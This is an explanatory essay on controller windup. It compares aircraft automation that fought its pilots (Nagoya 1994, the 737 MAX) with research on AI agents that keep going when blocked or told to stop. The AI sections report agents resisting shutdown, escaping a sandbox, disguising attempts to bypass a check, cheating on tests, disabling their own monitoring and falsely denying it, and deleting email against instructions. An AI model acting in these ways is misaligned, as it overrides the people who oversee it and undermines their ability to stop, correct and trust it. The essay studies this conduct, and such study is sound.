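The field guidance they review recommends switching the controller off instead. Back-calculation worked in this simulation because the growing sum soon drove the computed output past the valve's limit, which created a gap to correct. It received no signal that the heating was off. If the error had been small enough to keep the output within its limits, the sum would have grown uncorrected, as with the closed isolating valve in the earlier example. Switching the controller off avoids this problem, but it requires connecting the signal that stops the heating to the controller too.

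## Aircraft automation that fought its pilots

In the simulated building, the heating controller received no signal when someone turned the heating off. An aircraft's automation can likewise receive no signal when the pilot pushes on the controls. Two cases with full official investigations are the crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

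Both cases involve the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at an aircraft's tail. A pilot raises or lowers the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces along the stabilizer's rear edge that move with the control column. A motor can also tilt the whole stabilizer. Pilots call this trimming and use it to hold the aircraft's attitude without constantly pushing or pulling on the column. The motor changes the angle a little at a time, and the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it, so the angle accumulates the motor's movements like the integral term in a controller.

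### Nagoya, 1994

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's official account, reconstructs the flight from its data and voice recorders. The first officer was flying an Airbus A300-600R by hand towards the runway. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which put the flight guidance into go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thirteen seconds later one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not establish which one, but thinks the crew may have hoped to get back to the normal descent path. Because the guidance was still in go-around mode, the autopilots commanded a climb. The first officer kept pushing the column forward to descend, as the captain instructed.

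On this aircraft, a hard enough push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but left it in control of the stabilizer. The first officer moved the elevators one way while the autopilot moved the stabilizer the other way.

| Seconds after the autopilots engaged | Elevators, degrees nose-down | Stabilizer, degrees nose-up | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | First officer already pushing |
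| 7 | 5.6 | 6.7 | |
| 13 | 6.0 | 9.5 | |
| 19 | 8.5 | 12.3 | Stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit |
| 31 | 9.9 | 12.3 | First officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 45 | 14.1 | 12.3 | Captain takes over |
| 53 | 14.1 | 12.3 | Captain abandons the landing |

One degree of stabilizer movement has a considerably greater effect than one degree of elevator movement, so the two columns of angles are not equivalent. The stabilizer, including the elevators, has about three times the elevators' area.

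Three times during the approach, the voice recorder picked up a sound that was probably the first officer pressing the switch that trims the stabilizer. Pressing it would have been the direct way to undo the build-up, but the switch did nothing while an autopilot was engaged. Disconnecting the autopilots did not move the stabilizer either, and two seconds later the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

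The aircraft slowed, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, rose past 11.5 degrees. A protective function then raised the engines to maximum thrust to prevent a stall. With the stabilizer at its limit, the extra thrust pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the control column fully forward. After reducing thrust for a few seconds, the captain gave up the landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

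### Why Nagoya counts as windup

The accident meets all three conditions for windup. The stabilizer's angle was the stored state, and the first officer's push blocked the autopilot's elevator commands. The automatic trim received no information about the push, as Airbus had warned in the aircraft's operating manual. The stabilizer had moved only 1.4 degrees after 7 seconds of blocking, but after 19 seconds it had moved 7 degrees and could go no further.

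The mismatch between the autopilots' target and the crew's explains their conflict only while the autopilots were engaged. In go-around mode the autopilots were designed to climb, while the crew wanted to land. But in the 22 seconds after the first officer disconnected them, no autopilot was pursuing any target, and the stabilizer was still at its limit. Even after the captain decided to go around, as the autopilots had been trying to do, the stored trim was still far too much for that maneuver.

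Nagoya differs from the worked example in two ways. First, the excess in a saturated controller's integral term has no effect until the block ends, whereas the stabilizer acted on the aircraft the whole time, so the first officer had to hold the elevators further down to keep descending. Second, switching off a wound-up system can preserve the build-up. The controller in the example recovered by itself because it was still running, but after the autopilots were switched off at Nagoya, the stabilizer began to move back only when the captain used the trim switch.

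Windup was only part of the cause. The Commission lists twelve factors, including the position of the go lever, an unclear manual, poor coordination between the pilots and the lack of any warning that the stabilizer was out of position. Airbus originally designed an audible signal for stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it completely whenever an autopilot was in command. The crew still had a position indicator and two trim wheels that turned with the stabilizer, but these were not always in view, and the cockpit was dark.

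### Disconnecting the autopilot by force

Airbus had already developed a remedy after a 1985 incident in which the crew of another A300-600 pushed against an autopilot that was holding altitude, and the stabilizer moved to its limit. The remedy, a 1988 modification, disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column, except in go-around mode and during the final part of an automatic landing. The Nagoya aircraft had this modification from the factory, so it could detect a pilot's push and respond correctly in most modes, but it was in go-around mode.

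In February 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow pushed against an autopilot in go-around mode. The autopilot disconnected after a change of mode, but the stabilizer stayed almost fully nose-up. The aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and repeatedly stalled and climbed steeply before the crew regained control. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged.

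In June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin for a modification that would let 15 kilograms of force on the control wheel disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet, as it already did in other modes. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it. China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident. The Commission concludes that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its abnormal condition. The French authorities made the modification mandatory in August 1994.

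Below 400 feet, a pilot could still push against the autopilot and wind up the stabilizer. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (1994), objected to this gap in a letter written while the Japanese investigation was still under way. Airbus had argued that pilots would need only slight inputs so close to the ground. The NTSB replied that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit before landing, and recommended that a pilot's input should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. (Its letter gives the stabilizer's limit as 12.8 degrees, where the final report has 12.3.)

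The letter also describes how Boeing and Douglas aircraft dealt with the problem, and two of their methods resemble the standard remedies for windup. One disconnected the autopilot when its elevator command differed from the pilot's. Back-calculation uses the same kind of difference, but to correct the stored state rather than end automatic control. The other was a cutout switch that stopped the stabilizer motor when the pilot moved the column against the direction of trim, much as conditional integration stops a sum from growing.

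### The 737 MAX

On Boeing's 737 MAX, one automatic function was designed to bypass a cutout switch that stopped the stabilizer whenever the pilot pulled against its movement. The US regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) explains why. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they make the column feel lighter to pull than regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilts the stabilizer nose-down in these conditions so that the pull feels heavier. It operates only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Because MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot pulls the nose up, the cutout switch would have prevented it from working.

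The original version of MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, that sensor was a replacement miscalibrated by a repairer. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board, also after one sensor gave a false reading. In both cases, MCAS responded as if the angle of attack were dangerously high.

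A single MCAS command moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the longest command took about 9 seconds. The pilot could interrupt or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS issued another full command, regardless of the stabilizer's position.

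Suppose every command is the full 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees each time. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from either flight. The figures below show how far the stabilizer is from its starting position.

| MCAS command | After the command, degrees nose-down | After the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
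| 5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

If the pilot trims back c degrees after each command, the stabilizer is n × (2.5 − c) degrees from where it began after n cycles. Five commands and the waits between them take a little over a minute, not counting the time the pilot spends trimming. A pilot who trims back the full 2.5 degrees every time prevents the build-up but has to keep doing so for as long as the false reading lasts.

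With the sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS reset only when the pilot used the trim switch, so a pilot who never touched it would have faced only the first command. By the third cycle, the pilot who makes corrections is worse off, at 3.0 degrees after trimming compared with 2.5 for the pilot who never trims. Leaving the switch alone would still have been a poor strategy, because the pilot would have had to hold the column against the misplaced stabilizer. The effective response was to cut power to the stabilizer motor with a pair of switches on the centre console. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely.

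After the first crash, the FAA took that flight as a sign that an average crew could work out the fault and use the existing procedure. It ordered a revised procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX after the second crash, and its later review found that neither crew could manage the stabilizer's movement together with the other effects of the failed sensor.

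### Why MCAS is a different fault

MCAS meets one of the conditions for windup, since the stabilizer's angle accumulated. But the pilots did not block its output. Each command moved the stabilizer, and the pilots then moved it part of the way back. Unlike the automation at Nagoya, which lacked information about the pilot's action, MCAS also received the pilots' input. It paused while they trimmed, reset when they let go of the switch, and then started again.

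The two faults also grew differently. Stored trim at Nagoya increased with the time the first officer spent pushing. With MCAS, a brief tap on the trim switch caused the same reset as a long press, so the fault grew with the number of corrections and how far each fell short. In this respect MCAS is closer to back-calculation with a reversed sign, though the resemblance is only partial because a larger correction did not produce a larger command.

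*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned commentary on the FAA's findings, traces the single sensor, the repeated commands and their unlimited total to a breach of the rule that an aircraft must remain safe after any single failure without exceptional piloting skill. On this view, the main fault was relying on one sensor. Without the false reading, neither crew would have had to fight MCAS. But a second sensor would not have changed the reset, which would have made any other false activation repeat in the same way. The FAA listed the single sensor and the reset as separate safety issues. There were also causes outside the software, and Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors.

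### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA required Boeing to correct each part of the fault. The new software compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. This addresses the false reading. Remedies for windup include no equivalent check, since they all assume that the error signal is correct.

MCAS can now activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and only a return to a low angle resets it. The pilot's trim switch still pauses a command. MCAS may resume afterwards, but its total nose-down movement during the event cannot exceed one full command. In the illustration, the stabilizer would therefore stay at 1.0 degree after the first correction.

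Boeing also limited the total distance MCAS can move the stabilizer. Its earlier commands ignored the stabilizer's position. The software now compares the current position with the position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS before the difference becomes too large for the pilot to control with the column alone. This works like a cap on an integral term.

Another change affects how MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position when the angle of attack falls. If the pilot has trimmed in the meantime, MCAS undoes only the movement it has made since the pilot's last input, so the pilot's last setting becomes the starting point, as in bumpless handover. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 1.5 degrees nose-down, the pilot trims back 1.0, and MCAS then adds another 0.5. Once the angle of attack is low again, MCAS removes the 0.5 and leaves the stabilizer where the pilot had set it.

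### Disturbance, limit or command

A controller can treat a human input in three ways. It can treat the input as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and counteract it until the effect is gone. It can treat it as a limit, keeping its target but limiting its output to what the person allows. Or it can treat it as a command and change the target to match what the person has done.

How automation treats a pilot's push determines what the aircraft does when the pilot lets go. Suppose a pilot pushes the nose down by 3 degrees for ten seconds and then releases the column. If the automation treated the push as a disturbance and trimmed against it, the nose rises above its original position. If it treated the push as a limit, the nose returns to where it was. If it treated the push as a command, the nose stays 3 degrees lower. An AI agent could likewise treat a blocked action as an obstacle to get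 around, a boundary that leaves the rest of its task unchanged, or a sign that the person wants something else.

The A300-600 could respond in all three ways, depending on its mode. In go-around mode, the automatic trim worked against the pilot's push as if it were a disturbance. While the autopilot was capturing the descent path to the runway, the pilot could briefly push the aircraft off course, and the autopilot then resumed the same path. In control wheel steering mode, a push on the column changed the attitude that the autopilot held. The Commission thinks the Nagoya crew may have known the temporary override from earlier approaches and assumed that it worked throughout the approach.

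Disconnecting the autopilot avoids the choice because it leaves no automatic target to maintain or change, but it has to happen early. Disconnection at the 15-kilogram threshold would have ended automatic trimming before much trim had built up. The first officer disconnected the autopilot after 31 seconds, when the stabilizer was already at its limit.

The original MCAS used the stabilizer position the pilot had chosen only as the starting point for another full command, so it does not fit any of the three descriptions well. In the redesigned version, the pilot's trimming acts as a limit while the pilot holds the switch and as a command once the event is over.

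None of the three is right for every input. An autopilot has to cancel gusts, and MCAS is meant to make it harder for a pilot to pull the nose up. Treating every human input as a command would also be unsafe, because people touch controls by mistake. At Nagoya, the aircraft treated an accidental touch of the go lever as a command to climb, then trimmed against the first officer's deliberate push until the stabilizer reached its limit.

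## What AI agents do when they are blocked or told to stop

At Nagoya, investigators could follow the build-up directly because the flight data recorder logged the stabilizer's position every second. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI agent, so researchers have to work from what the agent did and wrote. They have observed agents facing shutdowns, rejections and stop messages in controlled tests, and companies and users have described agents that carried on after being blocked or told to stop in ordinary use. There is strong evidence that agents often continue, but it is much less clear that earlier blocks make them push harder, which windup requires.

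### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked in a sandbox, a computer environment with restricted outside access, on a short series of arithmetic problems that it requested one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. The model could make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and continue.

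In tests, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Some did this in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

Models also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected, because developers use the system prompt, which the model reads before any user message, for standing instructions that they generally intend to outrank those messages. The result is hard to explain as windup, because moving the instruction changes neither the task nor how long the model has been blocked.

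Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that the models were struggling with conflicting instructions, since they were told both to solve all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports tests in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the task | Compliance of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
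|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

Any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as non-compliance, even a brief look at the files. This was stricter than the measure used by Schlatter and colleagues, who counted only successful interference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. In the runs where Gemini did not comply with the plain instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning cited a need to complete the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part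 of the puzzle.

The two groups got different results from clearer instructions. Schlatter's group found that its clarified wording reduced interference but did not end it. The DeepMind researchers tried that wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own. Small differences in phrasing therefore matter, and a developer may not know in advance which phrasing is clear enough.

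BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published a one-week replication by a participant in one of its projects. Over 100 runs per condition, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study. With DeepMind's clarified instructions it never interfered, though zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a model given the clarified instructions may still reason that avoiding shutdown helps it finish, and comply only because it gives explicit instructions more weight. On this view, longer tasks or less complete instructions could bring the resistance back. One reply was that a narrow version of this reasoning is enough to explain the results, in which the model avoids a particular shutdown because it would stop a particular task. The two sides disagree about how far the behaviour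 will spread as models improve, but both accept that the models in these tests were trying to finish their work.

That makes the behaviour look like persistence. The notice arrived only once, so pressure could not build over a series of blocks. Resistance also disappeared when the task was already complete, whereas a wound-up controller keeps pushing after it reaches its target, like the car that had just climbed the hill. But nothing had blocked the model before it finished, so this comparison shows only that resistance depends on the work remaining, not what repeated blocks would have added.

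### A model trained to keep going

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way to act outside its sandbox.

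In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. It was told to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that step. As in the arithmetic tests, the model had two conflicting instructions.

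In the other case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around the check.

The model had full information about the block, unlike the automatic trim at Nagoya, and used it to plan its next attempt. This case therefore lacks one of the conditions for windup. In back-calculation, information about a block makes the controller push less. Here, it led the model to try a different method for the same aim.

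An hour of attempts can result from constant pressure as well as growing pressure. Suppose each attempt has a constant 2% chance of finding a weakness. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A model that gives up after one refusal will therefore find a weakness much less often than one that tries fifty times, even if neither pushes harder as it goes on. To show that pressure accumulated, OpenAI would need evidence that later attempts were more frequent or more forceful than earlier ones, and its account includes no such data.

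OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence has a result the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and decide whether it should continue.

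When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. These results support the monitoring but provide little evidence about the cause, since a monitor would catch a persistent agent and a wound-up one equally well. The memory training provides more. OpenAI reports that this training kept the model aligned through longer runs, which suggests that forgotten instructions were part of the problem, but it gives no figures.

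### Overstepping without a block

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of Slack's history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not.

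Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The first case fits that description fairly well, because an instruction meant for one search still affected a later repair. It doesn't fit windup, because nothing in the published details suggests that anyone had blocked either agent beforehand. It more closely resembles a controller using an outdated target, where the remedy is to update the target.

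Agents also overstep quite often in tests where nothing blocks them. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply there under the user's name. The researchers ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations.

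The sandbox deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the 19.2% is mainly useful here as a baseline for how agents behave when nothing blocks them. Any study of blocked agents needs such a comparison group, because an agent that breaks a rule after ten refusals might also have broken it after none. The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, since the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

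Agents overstepped at almost the same rate overall with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so some of the agents that asked would have been refused. Their group's lower rate is at most weak evidence that refusals don't strongly increase the pressure to overstep, because more cautious agents may ask more often and the comparison doesn't separate agents that were refused from those that got another answer.

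*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and an attractive forbidden shortcut. For 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding its authorization, so the violations were usually avoidable. The researchers call this behaviour drift, but the figure does not show whether violations become more likely as a run goes on.

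### Telling a running agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to review an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until Yue approved. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog article that quotes Yue's posts about the incident. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

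This probably happened because the real inbox was too large for the model to read at once. The harness shortened the transcript and appears to have dropped the rule about waiting for approval. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it said that it did and had violated it. That answer is weak evidence that the rule was still in the transcript during the deletions, because Yue's question reminded the agent of it.

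A missing rule would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent new instructions. It may not have received them in time, or it may have received them and carried on anyway. The article does not give enough detail to tell.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested these possibilities separately. The agents had to check a server's health with a series of commands and write a summary. After the first or second command, they received a notice to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

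GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. When the stop notice was in the command's output, they never mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still completed the task. They issued about 2.5 further commands on average, roughly the number needed to finish, and often mentioned the notice only at the end. Delivering a stop message to a model is therefore necessary but may not be enough to make it stop.

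In the same set-up, with the notice in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. On a simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and 20 of those 28 were Gemini runs. Munirathinam also tested a harness that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs because it did not rely on the model to stop.

The agents that ignored the notice mostly finished the remaining steps and ended there, as one would expect from persistence. But the same models were much more likely to withdraw when a notice at login told them to leave before they had started. GPT-4o did so in 75% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in all of them. Commitment to a task might build up once work begins, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, withdrawing at login in 55% of runs and stopping during the task in 80%. The notices also differed in wording and delivery,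 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of progress.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped, whether the notice came after one command or two, so their runs could not show whether progress affected stopping. The samples were also small, and even zero stops in 20 runs is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 17%. Most of the models were old by late 2026.

### Where pressure could accumulate

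Most of these cases can be explained without accumulation. If agents do wind up, something in or around them must act as the integral term.

The transcript is the most plausible candidate because it records every failed attempt. The agent that tuned the trapped-ion experiment seems to have become stuck this way, since it did better with a fresh transcript.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models tasks and rejected every answer, while another model scored the frustration in the responses from 0 to 10. The average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of Gemma's eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

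Soligo and colleagues also trained a calmer version of Gemma on 280 pairs of preferred and less preferred responses. In their standard tests, this cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. When they gave the calmer model the beginning of an extremely frustrated response to continue, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher for frustration. This is good evidence that frustrated text in a transcript can lead a model to express more frustration, even if it rarely does so unprompted, although expressing frustration is not the same as resisting an override.

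Unfinished work can also keep an agent going, but it resembles the current error more than a sum of past errors. It shrinks as the agent makes progress, and in the DeepMind tests resistance disappeared when no unfinished work remained. But a blocked agent can leave behind files, saved plans and half-finished changes. These remain after someone clears the transcript, much as the stored trim at Nagoya remained after the autopilots were off. A new agent that finds them may continue the old plan without any record that the earlier agent was blocked.

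An agent that loses track of its instructions can behave as if it had windup. Its drive to finish may stay the same throughout a run while the rule that restrains it loses influence or drops out of the transcript, so the agent oversteps more often later in the run. Repeating the rule should solve this problem, but it would do little for a wound-up controller, which already has the right target.

The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so they can't record how many times someone has blocked the agent. But they affect how strongly the model responds to its transcript. Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it increased expressed distress in Gemma models but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo models. Whether overrides during training can build up resistance in the weights is a separate question.

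### Repeated failure and emotion concepts

The network's internal activity is another possible store. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that rises with repeated failure. To find such patterns, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories and averaged the results for each emotion.

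The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one example, the pattern for "desperate" was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Artificially strengthening the pattern made cheating more common, and strengthening the pattern for "calm" made it less common. The "desperate" pattern sometimes led the model to cheat while its written reasoning remained composed, so reading the transcript may not reveal the pattern's influence. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

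The pattern is more like an assessment of the current situation, in which several recent failures count as a bad sign, than like an integral term. It rose with each failure and made rule-breaking more likely, which is close to what windup would require. But it subsided when the tests passed, whereas an integral term keeps its value when the error reaches zero.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found no persistent neural activity that holds an emotional state over time. The patterns they found mainly reflect whatever is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. But the model can refer back to the earlier conversation whenever it produces text, so it can keep track of a state without storing it anywhere else. If failures accumulate, they are probably stored in the transcript, and the internal activity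 results from reading it. Clearing the transcript should then remove both.

### Repeated rejection and rule-breaking

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, came closest to measuring whether pressure grows with the number of setbacks. They gave Gemma 3 27B between zero and seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies. Depending on the scenario, the model could then misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or quitting. They ran each of the 72 scenarios three times.

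The model misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections, an increase of about 16 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 20). Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 points. Conversation length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the neutral conversations had the same number of turns. The model misbehaved about half the time even without any rejection, which is as important as the increase.

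The researchers also measured internal patterns for frustration and desperation just before each opportunity to misbehave. Stronger readings were associated with more misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. For each increase of one standard deviation in either reading, the odds of misbehaviour were about 1.3 times as high. However, artificially strengthening the desperation pattern lowered misbehaviour by 4 points, about as much as a random change of the same size did. The artificial changes were small, so this is only weak evidence that the pattern did not cause misbehaviour.

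To separate the effects of the transcript from those of the weights, Jhaveri and colleagues gave identical conversation histories to the original model and to versions with extra training. After seven rejections, the original misbehaved in 65% of cases, while a version trained on its own correct solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, misbehaved in 48%. This version also misbehaved less after neutral histories, by about the same amount, so the training had lowered the baseline rate of misbehaviour without making the model less sensitive to rejection. Two other training methods reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection, but they also made the model worse at correcting errors.

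It is uncertain how long the effect lasts. In related conversations, the frustration in the model's writing built up turn by turn and fell almost to zero after one neutral turn, but its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated. The effect may be fairly narrow, since the researchers found no increase in errors after rejection on a separate arithmetic task.

Rejecting an agent's answer differs from overriding the agent. In the puzzle conversations, the user kept telling the model that it was still wrong and should think harder, whereas a user who sends a stop message wants it to do less. Seven failures are also good evidence that honest attempts won't work, so the answer key may look more useful to the model even if no pressure has built up. These comparisons also left the history in place, so they don't show whether removing it would remove the effect.

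### A test for accumulated pressure

To separate constant pressure from accumulated pressure, an experiment would have to vary only the number of past blocks. Suppose an agent has to send an email and update a calendar. The experimenter blocks its attempts to send the email 0, 2, 5 or 10 times, and adds neutral steps, such as routine calendar results, to the shorter histories so that all the transcripts have the same length and the instructions appear in the same place.

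The experimenter then lifts the block, tells the agent that the email is no longer needed and gives it another task in the same mailbox. This matches the change of target at step 21 of the worked example. Any further attempt to send the email is a push in the wrong direction. Pressure has accumulated if such attempts become more frequent or last longer as the number of past blocks rises, but not if the agents make the same number of attempts after ten blocks as after none. The change of target is important because an agent that still has a reason to send the email may be right to retry in response to a temporary fault.

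In the second stage, the experimenter clears the transcript and gives the agent the same rules and the same new task, with no record of the blocks. Further versions can leave the old files in place or restore them to their original state. The results should differ depending on the cause of the agent's behavior.

| Cause of the push | More past blocks, same length | Longer transcript, no blocks | Cleared transcript, rules restated |
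|---|---|---|---|
| Firm goal or trained tendency | No change | No change | No change |
| Build-up in the transcript | Stronger | No change | Returns to the level without blocks |
| Lost instruction | No change | Stronger | Returns to normal |
| Work left in files | Stronger if blocks leave more behind | No change | Continues until someone restores the files |

The experimenter has to assign the number of blocks at random. In ordinary use, an agent that pushes harder from the start will run into more blocks, so the records would show a link between blocks and pressure even if the blocks had no effect. The experimenter should also count attempts per opportunity. As with the 2% chance of finding a weakness, the chance of at least one violation rises with the number of opportunities even when the pressure is constant.

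Another version should test whether the agent is affected by going through repeated refusals or just by knowing about them. The agent starts with a transcript cleared of everything except one sentence saying that the mail server had refused ten earlier attempts. If this sentence has the same effect as the full history, the agent is responding to the fact that it was refused, and replacing the history with a summary would not remove the problem. If only the full history increases the pressure, the repetition itself matters.

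The experiment needs fairly large samples. With 20 runs in each group, the margin of error for a difference such as 49% against 65% would be about 30 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a difference of that size.

A limited search found no study that has run this test on agents whose actions people block. Jhaveri and colleagues ran something close to the first stage, but with one model and with rejected answers instead of blocked actions. The remaining versions would need only ordinary test environments. Testing several different numbers of blocks would also show how any increase develops. A steady rise with each further block would match the worked example. An agent that changes its behaviour after the first block and then stays the same through the next nine has probably just changed its plan.

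## Windup inside machine-learning systems

Whether repeated blocks build up pressure in an AI agent is still an open question. But some software that trains and steers AI models contains an integrator in the engineering sense. The integrator can wind up, and several designers have added protection against this.

### A penalty weight that accumulates

In constrained reinforcement learning, a developer wants an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some cost under a limit. The agent might be a simulated robot that earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. A common method trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where the weight λ is known as the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of experience, the training program updates the weight:

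- λ ← λ + K·(C − d), but never below zero

Here C is the average cost in the batch, d is the limit, and K is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price that rises while the policy is over its cost budget and can fall once the policy is safe.

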